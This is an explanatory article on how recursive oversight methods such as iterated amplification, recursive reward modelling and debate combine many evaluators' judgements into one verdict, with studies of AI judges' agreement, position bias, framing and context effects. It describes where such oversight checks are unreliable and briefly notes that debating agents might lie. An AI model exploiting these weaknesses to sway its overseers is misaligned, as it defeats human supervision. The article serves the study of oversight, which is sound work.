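# Consistency of judgements in recursive oversight

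## How recursive oversight turns many judgements into one verdict

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for checking work that is too large or difficult for one evaluator. These methods split a question about the work into smaller questions, give each to a separate evaluator (a person or an AI model), and combine the answers into one verdict. AI safety researchers proposed the main versions in 2018 so that people could supervise AI systems whose output they could not assess unaided. Benchmark developers have since used the same structure to grade long answers and large pieces of software.

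Because the evaluators work separately, their judgements may be inconsistent. Two evaluators can judge the same passage differently, and the verdict may then depend on which of them read it. Consistency is distinct from correctness, which is whether the judgements are true, and evaluators can have either without the other.

### Why split a task, and how

The most obvious reason to split up an evaluation is length. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt. Working with an author of each paper, they broke the requirements down until they estimated that an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 separate requirements. Other tasks would be too hard for an evaluator whatever their length. In *Scalable agent alignment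 via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) mention machine code, corporate networks, and introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects take time to appear.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a method for questions that a person can divide into parts but cannot answer whole. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, for example, the person asks which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of an AI model answer these subquestions, and the person weighs the answers and decides. The model then learns to make such decisions directly, so its copies can help more with harder questions. The question of cost can then be divided into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption, which can be divided further. With luck,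 nobody has to read all the material, since each question needs only part of it. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. But a hand-written program divided the questions, so, as they acknowledge, the experiments provide no evidence that people can divide messy real questions well.

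Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, applies the same idea to feedback. A reward model learns from a user's ratings to score the behaviour of an AI agent. The user first trains an agent on a task simple enough to rate alone, and that agent then helps the user rate the next agent on a harder task. If the harder task is writing a fantasy novel, the helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the user rates the book using their notes. Leike and colleagues insist that the helpers together cover every aspect of the task, because training may change any unrated aspect in arbitrary ways. They left open whether the helpers' mistakes grow or fade as the chain gets longer.

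In debate, two AI agents split up a question by arguing about it. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), each agent gives an answer, the agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one agent, Alice, proposes Alaska and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They could have argued about beaches or the weather instead, so the possible debates form an enormous tree, and the judge sees only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about the whole tree if both agents are strong, since each will attack the other's weakest point. This argument depends on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat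 as an empirical matter. A judge who sees only one path also cannot notice that a debater would have used a word differently on another. Later versions of debate tried to fix this with cross-examination.

By 2026, the AI model often splits up the task itself. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to hand parts of a task to copies of itself. Before each copy starts, the model writes the weighted criteria for scoring that copy's work. The paper starts from a problem that affects the whole field. People can usually check the final result, but the subtasks that a model invents come with no correct answers. Without those answers, agreement between judgements is one of the few things people can measure.

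### The tree and its aggregation rules

Each of these schemes is a tree of questions. The root is the original question, and the verdict is its answer. A leaf is a question that an evaluator judges directly, without dividing it further. A judgement is the answer to any question below the root. The path is the chain of questions from the root to a leaf, and it determines what the evaluator has to decide and what material the evaluator sees. In PaperBench, an evaluator checking whether the code implements a method sees the source code but not the results, while an evaluator checking whether the results match the paper sees the results but not the source code. A cut is a boundary like this, where someone divides a task or a text into parts for separate judgement.

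An aggregation rule turns the answers to subquestions into the answer to the question above them. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark from researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon, uses several such rules together to grade AI systems that search the web. Each of its 130 tasks has its own tree of questions, with 50 on average and 603 in the largest. The leaves are simple checks, such as whether a cited web page supports a statement in the answer, and each scores 0 or 1.

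One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The wardrobe scores 0 if it fails any of its requirements. The five pieces count equally, so an answer with four good pieces and one failure scores 0.8. The budget is a critical item, so if the furniture costs too much, the whole answer scores 0 however well the pieces fit. Staying within the budget adds nothing to the average. In general, a question scores 0 if any of its critical subquestions scores below 1. Otherwise it scores the mean of its non-critical subquestions, or 1 if it has none. This is harsh when a critical subquestion's score is itself an average, because 0.9 then counts as failure. Some questions also need to be checked in order, since there is no point in checking the email address of a paper's first author if the system has found the wrong paper.

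In PaperBench, the score of each question is the weighted average of the scores below it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software toolkit for grading against lists of criteria, also allows negative weights, so that a listed fault subtracts from the score. Often the weights are equal. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), this lets a judgement that the evaluator was unsure of move the score as much as a confident one. Majority voting tends to be used to combine several evaluators' answers to a single question. In Autorubric, a user can put one criterion to a panel of models and take the majority, take a weighted vote, require unanimity, or accept a single yes.

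The rule for combining judgements can matter as much as the judgements themselves. If four of five leaves pass, the question above them fails when all must pass, passes under a majority rule, and scores 0.8 with equal weights. If one of the five leaves is critical, the question scores 0 when that leaf is the one that failed and 0.75 when another did. In Mind2Web 2, the same leaf judgements gave OpenAI's Deep Research, the best of the AI systems compared, an average root score of 0.54 but a perfect score on only 28% of the tasks.

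### One paragraph, two paths

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A company reports a trial of a new drug, and the root question is whether the trial justifies approving it. This question has two subquestions, whether the benefit is shown and whether the drug is safe. The investigators write in one paragraph of the company's report that 12% of patients dropped out. Both subquestions lead to this paragraph, the first because patients who left have no final measurement, and the second because they may have left because of side effects. One evaluator calls the paragraph adequate, and another calls it a flaw.

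Both evaluators' positions are defensible. Suppose 100 patients took the drug, 100 took a placebo, and 12 left each group. Among the 88 who stayed in each group, 60 improved on the drug and 53 on the placebo, or 68% against 60%. If the patients who left fared like those who stayed, the drug works. But if every drug patient who left failed to improve and every placebo patient who left did improve, the figures become 60% and 65%, and the drug no longer shows a benefit. The first evaluator finds that extreme case far-fetched, while the second wants the investigators to rule it out.

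Medical reviewers use a very similar procedure. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes RoB 2, which Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews of medical evidence, recommends for judging whether a trial's result is trustworthy. Reviewers answer a series of fairly factual questions, use the answers to judge each of five areas, including missing outcome data, and take the least favourable of these judgements as the overall one. Every area is in effect a critical item, although reviewers may override the resulting judgement if they give a reason. Cochrane's guidance also includes the number of withdrawals due to adverse events among the measures of harm.

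### Four kinds of inconsistency

Inconsistency between evaluators occurs when two evaluators answer the same question about the same paragraph differently. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials*, looked for such cases among 78 trials that had each appeared in more than one Cochrane review on high blood pressure. The reviews all used an older version of the procedure. They differed on missing outcome data for 16 of the 63 trials that allowed a comparison. Across all the areas of bias, the most common reason for disagreement was that reviewers had extracted different information from the same trial, so they often weren't weighing the same evidence. Babic, Tokalic and colleagues (2019), in *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent*, suspect that vague instructions are a cause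 of the inconsistency they found.

An evaluator can also be inconsistent over time. A reviewer might call the dropout paragraph adequate today and flawed next week, or an AI model might answer the same question differently in two sessions. An evaluator's self-consistency is how often it repeats its judgement. Researchers usually report it, like agreement between evaluators, with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

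Inconsistency between paths is harder to recognise, because different answers on two paths can both be right. A reader assessing benefit may find a loss of 12% tolerable, while a reader assessing safety objects that the investigators give no reasons for it, but the two have answered different questions. Higgins and colleagues allow for this by having reviewers judge each result of a trial separately, and Yao and colleagues left 13 trials out of their comparison on missing data because the reviews had looked at different outcomes. Two paths are inconsistent when they rely on incompatible accounts of the same fact, as when the benefit evaluator assumes that patients left for reasons unrelated to the drug and the safety evaluator concludes that they left because of side effects.

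Claims can also be jointly inconsistent, meaning that they cannot all be true, even when every pair of them is compatible. Suppose three evaluators each accept one claim about the trial: everyone who left did so because of side effects or because they felt no benefit; nobody left because of side effects; nobody left because they felt no benefit. Since 12% of the patients left, these claims cannot all be true, but any two of them can, so someone who compared the judgements two at a time would never find the problem. Majority voting can produce such a set even when each evaluator is consistent, which is known as the doctrinal paradox. Christiano and colleagues guarded against inconsistency in their puzzles with a program that returned a question mark whenever the answers to subquestions did not fit together, for instance when the model named a first stop on a route that had no link to the start.

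Any of these conflicts may disappear before reaching the root. Those that reach it produce contradictory verdicts, which can be of two kinds. Two evaluations of one root question can give opposite answers, as when one team approves the drug and another rejects it on the same report. Or one system can accept two root claims that cannot both be true, such as that the trial shows the drug works and, when someone asks separately, that the trial lost too many patients to show anything. Verdicts can also differ without contradicting each other. Yao and colleagues derived overall verdicts using a critical-item rule, under which a single high-risk area makes the whole trial high-risk. These verdicts differed between reviews for 34 of the 78 trials, but in only three did one review's judgements yield "low" and another's "high". In the other 31, one side was "unclear".

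### Consistent and wrong, inconsistent and right

Suppose that every evaluator follows a rule of thumb that losses below 15% are harmless, but the patients who left the drug trial were the ones the drug had made ill. All the evaluators would wrongly call the paragraph adequate, every time and on both paths. Something similar may happen with AI evaluators. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) had four models from the spring of 2025 apply RoB 2 to 100 trials twice. The models matched their own earlier answers with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.52, but matched the published human judgements with a kappa of only 0.06 to 0.13, and they leaned towards finding concerns. However, the human judgements are an unreliable standard, as Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to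 0.20 with RoB 2.

For the opposite case, suppose that 6 of the 12 patients who left the drug group did so because of side effects. Four evaluators who see only the report estimate 3, 5, 7 and 9. No two agree, but their average is exactly right because their errors cancel out. Errors don't cancel out this way among models that all lean towards finding concerns.

A disagreement also doesn't show who made the mistake. In a test of Mind2Web 2's AI evaluators, a person judged 720 leaves afresh and differed from the evaluators on 35. A developer experienced in building those evaluators reviewed the 35 disagreements and traced 27 to errors by the person. Another arose because two web pages gave different years, 2016 and 2017, for the same fact. The person had relied on one page, while the AI evaluator needed only one page in support. The developer was hardly neutral, and reviewed only the disagreements.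 If the person and the AI evaluator made the same mistake on any of the other 685 leaves, the check counted it as a correct judgement.

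## Whether evaluators agree with each other and with themselves

In the test, Mind2Web 2's AI evaluators and the person gave the same judgement on 685 of 720 leaves, or 95%. This share of matching judgements is called the raw agreement. It is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the leaves passed. If nearly all did, two evaluators who passed every leaf without reading it would agree even more often.

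### Correcting agreement for chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for this as follows:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each evaluator kept the same overall pass rate but handed out the passes at random. Suppose two evaluators read the same 100 passages of the drug company's report and call each one adequate or a flaw:

| | Evaluator B: adequate | Evaluator B: flaw | Total |
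|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator A: adequate** | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| **Evaluator A: flaw** | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 88 + 2 = 90 passages, so pₒ is 0.90. Each calls 93% of the passages adequate. By chance alone, both would say "adequate" on 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of passages and "flaw" on 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, so pₑ is 0.87. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. It is low because the evaluators hardly agree about flaws. At least one of them found a flaw in 12 passages, but both found one in only 2. If each had called half the passages flawed and they had still agreed on 90, pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Agreement about flaws matters a great deal in a tree with critical items, where one failed leaf can decide the verdict.

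Rao and Callison-Burch had an AI model grade students' answers to chemistry questions. On one criterion, which nearly all the students met, the model agreed with the human grader on 93% of 29 answers, but kappa was 0. A grader who passed every student would have agreed with the human about as often.

A kappa of 0 can also result from the test items. If one evaluator gives the same answer every time, pₒ and pₑ are equal, and kappa is 0 however careful the other evaluator is. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) describe how this could have spoiled part of their test of 21 AI models as evaluators. One of their three benchmarks, RewardBench, consists of pairs of answers, and the usual software puts the better answer first in every pair. The correct label is then always "A", and every model gets a kappa of 0. When they shuffled the order, the same models got kappas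 between 0.62 and 0.90. Because kappa depends on how common each judgement is, no single value is good for every purpose.

Norman and colleagues also report kappas 34 to 41 points below raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers that human experts had judged. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, can explain only part of the gap. They put chance agreement (pₑ) at about one third, which would make kappa about 0.78 when raw agreement is 85%, but they report about 0.48. The rest of the gap probably comes from comparisons that people had called ties, which Norman and colleagues excluded when computing raw agreement but apparently included when computing kappa.

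Kappa works for two evaluators and a fixed set of labels. Krippendorff's alpha also works for larger groups, for incomplete data and for numerical scores:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between judgements of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two judgements, regardless of item. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference, so small differences count for less than large ones. Alpha uses the same scale as kappa, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. By convention, researchers want an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

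Alpha also counts differences in strictness, which a correlation ignores. Suppose one evaluator scores three reports 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2 and 3. Their scores correlate perfectly, but they differ by 2 on every report, so Dₒ is 4. The average squared difference between all pairs of the six scores is also 4, which makes alpha 0. If the pass mark is 3, the first evaluator passes every report and the second passes only the last.

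### How often an evaluator repeats itself

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on the question. The rate was 2.9% on about half the questions and 23.6% on the rest. In the worst case it was 56%, which was possible because the models could also declare a tie. Yagubyan deliberately picked answers of similar quality (both averaged more than 9 out of 10 when the models scored them separately), so evaluators may well be more consistent on ordinary material.

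Other studies have found both higher and lower self-consistency. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 models judged the same datasets five times with each of three prompts, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. The two models in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) repeated their scores exactly 97.3% and 92.3% of the time. But Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette* (2025), found ratings that were almost arbitrary in the worst case, and the models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested were also far from consistent.

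Some of this spread comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The 12 models above ran at temperature 0, the least random setting, while Yagubyan's main experiment used 1. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature to 0, the share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining minority verdicts to small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process each request.

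Taking the majority of repeated verdicts helps to show what a model usually answers, but it is least effective on close questions, where an evaluator varies most. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time. The majority of three verdicts matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. These are averages, and the less steady questions needed 15 verdicts to reach 90%, while even 50 were too few to reach 95%. Probability explains the difference. If a model picks one answer 90% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts will be that answer 97% of the time. If the model picks it only 55% of the time, the majority of 11 will be that answer just 63% of the time.

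### How often evaluators agree with each other

Yagubyan's two models reached the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 questions (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. Each majority came from 50 verdicts, so most of the random variation had averaged out, and much of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between the models. In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1-mini declared a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner, so the models may have differed partly in how large a gap they required to pick a winner.

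Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison is the most like recursive oversight because their evaluators answered leaf questions. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, used 931 weighted criteria to check reports that three AI research systems had written on 65 questions. The two models agreed in 78.5% of the 2,793 resulting pairs of judgements, with a kappa of 0.53. Agreement was highest on reports from the weakest system, xAI's, perhaps because both models detected the same obvious omissions.

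Kappa was lowest, at 0.31, on the core criteria for Google's system, which scored best. An overseer would most want agreement on the important points of strong work, and the models did agree on 77% of these judgements, compared with 73% on the same system's minor criteria, where kappa was 0.42. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 67% on the core criteria and 54% on the minor ones, presumably because both models passed most of the core criteria. So although the models disagreed less often on the core criteria, they seldom agreed on which ones the system had failed.

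*Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) reports far less agreement. Nine AI models each scored 120 items three times, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.042, barely above chance. On two of the qualities they scored, alpha was negative.

This result is extreme compared with others. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three evaluators reached alphas between 0.42 and 0.68, depending on what they were scoring. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, alphas for pairs of evaluators ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. Four evaluators reached 0.87 in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vague questions about images.

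The choice of items accounts for some of the range. The alpha of 0.87 came from a sample with 50 responses from each fifth of the scoring scale. This guaranteed many very good and very bad responses, which increases Dₑ and so raises alpha. A tree of questions about competent work would have fewer of these easy cases. Nasser's figure may also be lower because some of the nine models were harsher than others. Differences in strictness don't explain the low alphas in MÖVE, however, because the evaluators' rankings agreed no better than their scores. Evaluators who differed only in strictness would have ranked the responses alike.

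Evaluators who disagree on individual judgements can still agree almost perfectly when ranking whole AI systems. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, four evaluators ranked the competing models with a concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. Each model's rank is based on many judgements, so individual differences largely cancel out. Rao and Callison-Burch's evaluators likewise put the three research systems in the same order overall, but agreed on the order for only 15 of the 65 questions. Since recursive oversight usually involves judging one piece of work, agreement on benchmark rankings is weak evidence that its verdicts will agree.

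### Random variation and stable differences

A numerical judgement can be written as a sum of three parts:

judgement = correct value + evaluator's lean + random error

An evaluator's bias is its usual tendency to go too high or too low. Averaging *n* answers from the same evaluator reduces the variance of the random error to 1/*n* of its original size, provided the errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce the bias. Suppose that 6 patients left a drug trial because of side effects, and an evaluator tends to count 3 too many, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2. After 100 repeats, the average will be close to 9, with a standard error of 0.2, which is still about 3 too high.

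Some evaluators are consistently much harsher or more lenient than others. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 AI models scored essays from ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above human markers and the harshest scored 189 points below them. Yet every model's scores correlated with the human scores about equally well, at 0.47 to 0.56, so correlations alone would not have revealed the difference. Averaging all the models' scores would not have removed the bias, because 11 of the 12 were harsher than the human markers.

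Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern in pass-or-fail judgements. Their two evaluators disagreed 600 times, and in 452 of these cases Gemini passed a criterion that Claude failed. If both were equally strict and erred at random, the disagreements would have split about evenly. Gemini's more frequent passes raised scores, and OpenAI's research system averaged 0.77 with Gemini as the evaluator but 0.62 with Claude. Nobody checked the disputed criteria independently, so it is unclear whether Gemini was too lenient or Claude too strict.

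Evaluators can also differ in ways that a single measure of strictness doesn't capture. One might be hard on weak evidence and easy on poor writing, while another does the reverse. Nasser trained a program to guess which of the nine models had produced a set of scores, and it was right 77% of the time, against 11% for random guessing. It distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.2, both OpenAI models, 99.6% of the time. Although the models disagreed almost as much as chance would predict, each had a recognisable pattern of scoring. In a tree, the choice of model for a leaf may therefore affect the answer more than random variation between runs does, and running the same model again won't reveal this effect.

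### Favouring the answer shown first

Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, is particularly well studied. Imagine an evaluator that compares 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs one answer is clearly better, and the evaluator picks it. In the other 40 it can't tell which is better, and it always picks the one shown first. Reversing the order of the answers in every pair will change those 40 verdicts. Repeating the test in the original order will change none, so anyone who checks only that way may conclude that the evaluator is perfectly reliable.

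Norman and colleagues found that models can be highly repeatable and still have position bias. They showed models each pair of answers in both orders, three to five times at temperature 0. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable model they tested, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs on MT-Bench, but it also had the strongest position bias, at 0.192 on an index where 0 means no bias. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Claude Opus 4.6 was also highly repeatable, with an alpha of 0.958, but had almost no bias, at 0.004.

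The effect of order was often larger on harder material. JudgeBench, another of their benchmarks, has 350 items with objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Reversing the order of the answers changed 37% of Qwen's verdicts on JudgeBench, but only 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's. For the median model, it changed 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. One plausible reason is that models more often can't tell two answers apart when the question is harder. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the models might behave differently when allowed to reason fully.

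Position bias can also look like random variation. If someone shuffles the order of the answers before every repeat, the evaluator in the example will seem to choose at random on 40 of the pairs. Yagubyan did shuffle the order, so some of the 13.6% of minority verdicts may be due to position. Shuffling does let the bias average out over repeats. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 questions and interprets this as a preference for the first position. GPT-4o-mini had also written answer A in every pair, so it may have preferred its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

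In recursive oversight, position bias matters most in debate, where a judge compares two sides and one speaks first. It matters less to an evaluator who checks a single statement, but such an evaluator can also be steady for bad reasons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven models on texts before and after small edits. Some edits changed only the style, and others changed the quality that the models were supposed to assess. Models that scored 0.945 for staying steady under changes of style scored only 0.319 for responding to changes of substance. They tended to notice when a claim was broadened but not when it was worded more firmly. In the drug report, an evaluator with this weakness might give the same judgement whether the investigators wrote that side effects "may explain" the dropouts or that they "explain" them.

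### When there is no single right answer

Some disagreements between evaluators must involve a mistake. If one evaluator reads that 12% of patients left a drug trial and another reads 15%, at least one is wrong. But two evaluators who both read 12% may still disagree about whether that is too many, because one demands stronger evidence before approving a drug. Adding more evaluators wouldn't resolve that disagreement, since a majority would only show which standard is more common.

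Agreement tends to be lower on questions that call for interpretation. In HumanAgencyBench, one pair of evaluators reached an alpha of 0.93 on whether an assistant left important decisions to the user, but 0.63 on whether it encouraged learning. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), models agreed fairly well on whether a response to a violent request was a refusal but poorly on whether responses were culturally sensitive. Rao and Callison-Burch's evaluators disagreed on 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis and 21% of all criteria.

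Evaluators disagree considerably even on questions of fact. The highest alpha in MÖVE was 0.68, for the factual correctness of answers to questions. For the factual correctness of summaries, it was 0.55. Differences of taste can hardly explain this disagreement, so either some evaluators made mistakes or the instructions left unclear what counts as correct.

People also disagree with each other. Yagubyan cites earlier studies in which human evaluators agreed on 81% of comparisons in MT-Bench and 66% in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. At least some of this disagreement reflects personal standards. A team including Williams (2026) collected 4,200 preference judgements from 32 trained annotators, then gave a language model examples of one annotator's choices and reasoning and had it predict that person's other judgements. The examples improved its predictions by up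 to 9.9 percentage points, which would not have happened if the annotators differed only because of purely random errors.

The team concludes that disagreement in open-ended evaluation is meaningful, not noise. Nasser similarly describes each AI model as having its own theory of quality, and objects that averaging their scores produces a verdict that matches no model's standards. This is a good objection if the standards are all defensible, but predictability doesn't show that they are, because a bias is predictable too. Qwen's preference for one position is as stable as any personal standard, and nobody would defend it as a view about quality. A better test is whether the evaluator can give a relevant reason for the difference, and whether the evaluators still disagree when they have the same information. The disagreements that Yao and colleagues traced to differences in the information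 extracted from a trial would probably fail this test.

When evaluators' standards differ, someone who needs one verdict must therefore choose a standard. In the drug trial, whoever sets the question could ask whether the drug would still beat the placebo in the extreme case described earlier, instead of whether the dropouts are a flaw. The answer is no, and evaluators who disagree can check the arithmetic. Whoever sets the question must still judge whether approval should depend on that case, but can do so once, before the evaluators begin.

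## The same passage judged in different surroundings

Most of the tests so far gave every evaluator the same material. In a tree, two paths can lead to the same paragraph in different contexts, and even a perfectly self-consistent evaluator may then judge it differently. To study this, researchers keep a claim fixed and vary the question that leads to it, the text next to it, or the other criteria the evaluator applies at the same time.

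### The question above the passage

An evaluator reading the drug report's paragraph on dropouts might be asked "Are the dropouts a flaw?" or "The dropouts aren't a flaw, are they?" The evidence is the same, so the answers should match. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on cases from law, finance and medicine. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain in a small-claims court, and the model has to choose the area of law. The models answered 55% to 62% of neutral multiple-choice questions correctly. They scored 67% to 90% when the question suggested the right answer and 28% to 61% when it suggested a wrong one. Mistral 7B scored 88% with right suggestions and 28% with wrong ones, while the scores for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, were 67% and 61%.

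Kim and colleagues also wrote about 60 yes-or-no questions per case, and no model answered all of them correctly for even one case. Wording only partly explains this, because the models got just 52% to 61% of the individual questions right, and guessing would get 50%. The models also had to answer immediately, and newer models that reason first may be harder to sway.

The opposite problem is an evaluator that would seem consistent across two paths because its answers hardly depend on the question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for grading health advice but left the advice unchanged. Every judgement should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in tests with Google's Gemma and 32.2% in tests with Meta's LLaMA.

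### The text around the passage

A sentence cut out of a document can lose the words that show what it is about. Fact-checking systems often have this problem because they split a text into short claims and check each one against a source. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) measured the effect on biographies written by language models. A small model checked bare claims, such as "She has appeared in several television series", against Wikipedia, then checked the same claims with context added, such as "Susan Sarandon has appeared in several television series."

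The added context changed 19.1% of the judgements: 16.25% of all judgements went from unsupported to supported and 3.26% went the other way. (These add up to 19.5%, so one of the published figures must be slightly wrong.) Nearly half of the changes to "supported" involved replacing a pronoun. The average share of supported claims rose from 36% to 48%, although the biographies were the same.

Some judgements changed to "unsupported" because the context made a vague claim specific. The model accepted that "the sitcom" had featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor, but rejected the claim once it named *The Matt Payne Show*. In another case the context was wrong. The claim that a wrestler "began his wrestling career" was true, but the rewritten version gave him another wrestler's name, and the model rejected the whole sentence. Wanner and colleagues therefore had the model judge the bare claim,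 with the rewritten version only as background. Compared with judging the bare claim alone, this changed 17.0% of judgements, almost all of them to "supported".

A change to "supported" isn't necessarily a correction, since context could also make an evaluator too lenient. *ContextClaim* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o on 6,666 claims that people had labelled as supported or refuted. Adding context improved F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by just over one point. Recall rose but precision fell, so the context led to new errors as well as corrections. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) similarly measures how often explaining unfamiliar terms changes safety judgements and whether the judgements improve.

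The surrounding text may also include other opinions. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six models rate the same answers with and without replies from six named people. On questions about common misconceptions, seeing the replies led Mistral 7B to give higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Four other models, including GPT-4o, did the opposite, perhaps because an answer looks worse beside a better one. No single adjustment could correct for effects in both directions. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier evaluator's score can also make a judge's rating less independent.

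However, hiding all such material would also remove information that helps models recognize correct answers. When Guerra and colleagues showed the models the correct answer, the share of correct answers that received a 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 73.3% to 97.5%.

### The other criteria on the page

A system can ask an evaluator about one criterion at a time or about a whole list at once. The usual reason for asking separately is to avoid the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements that should be independent. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented the effect in human ratings in 1920. An evaluator who dislikes how the drug report handles dropouts might also mark down its statistics, and the aggregation rule would then count one bad impression twice.

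Halo is hard to measure because good writers tend to have both good grammar and good arguments, so even an accurate evaluator's scores for the two will be correlated. Researchers therefore look for correlation beyond what real differences in quality explain. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, scoring each of the five ENEM essay criteria in a separate request roughly halved this correlation, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six inexpensive models. On two other sets of essays, no model showed more halo than the worse of two trained human markers. But the estimates depend heavily on the method used. For the same human markers, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 with one method and from 0.36 to 0.59 with another.

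Some models still separate criteria well. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two models distinguished four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did, while crowd workers gave all four nearly the same score.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) directly compared the two ways of asking. Three models each made 5,003 judgements on 1,021 pieces of work, including chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies. They judged one criterion at a time and then, eight days later, whole lists of criteria. To see how much judgements would change even when the request stayed the same, the researchers also repeated the whole-list requests for 106 of the pieces, covering 529 judgements.

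| Model | Changed between separate and whole-list judging | Changed when repeating whole-list judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

On the 106 repeated pieces, switching methods changed more judgements than a rerun did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The other criteria on the page therefore seem to affect the judgements, but ordinary variation could account for more than half of the changes. Model updates during the eight days may also have contributed.

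Judging the whole list at once raised agreement with human labels by only 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. The gains for Luna and Gemini came entirely from one set of learners' essays. Elsewhere, whole-list judging introduced about as many errors as it corrected. On the essays, it raised Luna's accuracy on syntax from 13% to 31% but lowered it on cohesion from 45% to 33%. A halo effect could produce this pattern by pulling the scores for different criteria together, but whether it did can't be determined from the accuracy figures alone.

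*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a clearer effect in older models, whose repeated judgements matched at least 98% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations on up to ten criteria each, both one criterion at a time and with the whole list together. The two sets of judgements agreed on 89% of the criteria, but on every criterion for only 36% of the conversations. When the researchers added criteria from unrelated conversations to a test on scientific questions, the model kept all its original scores for only 20% of the answers.

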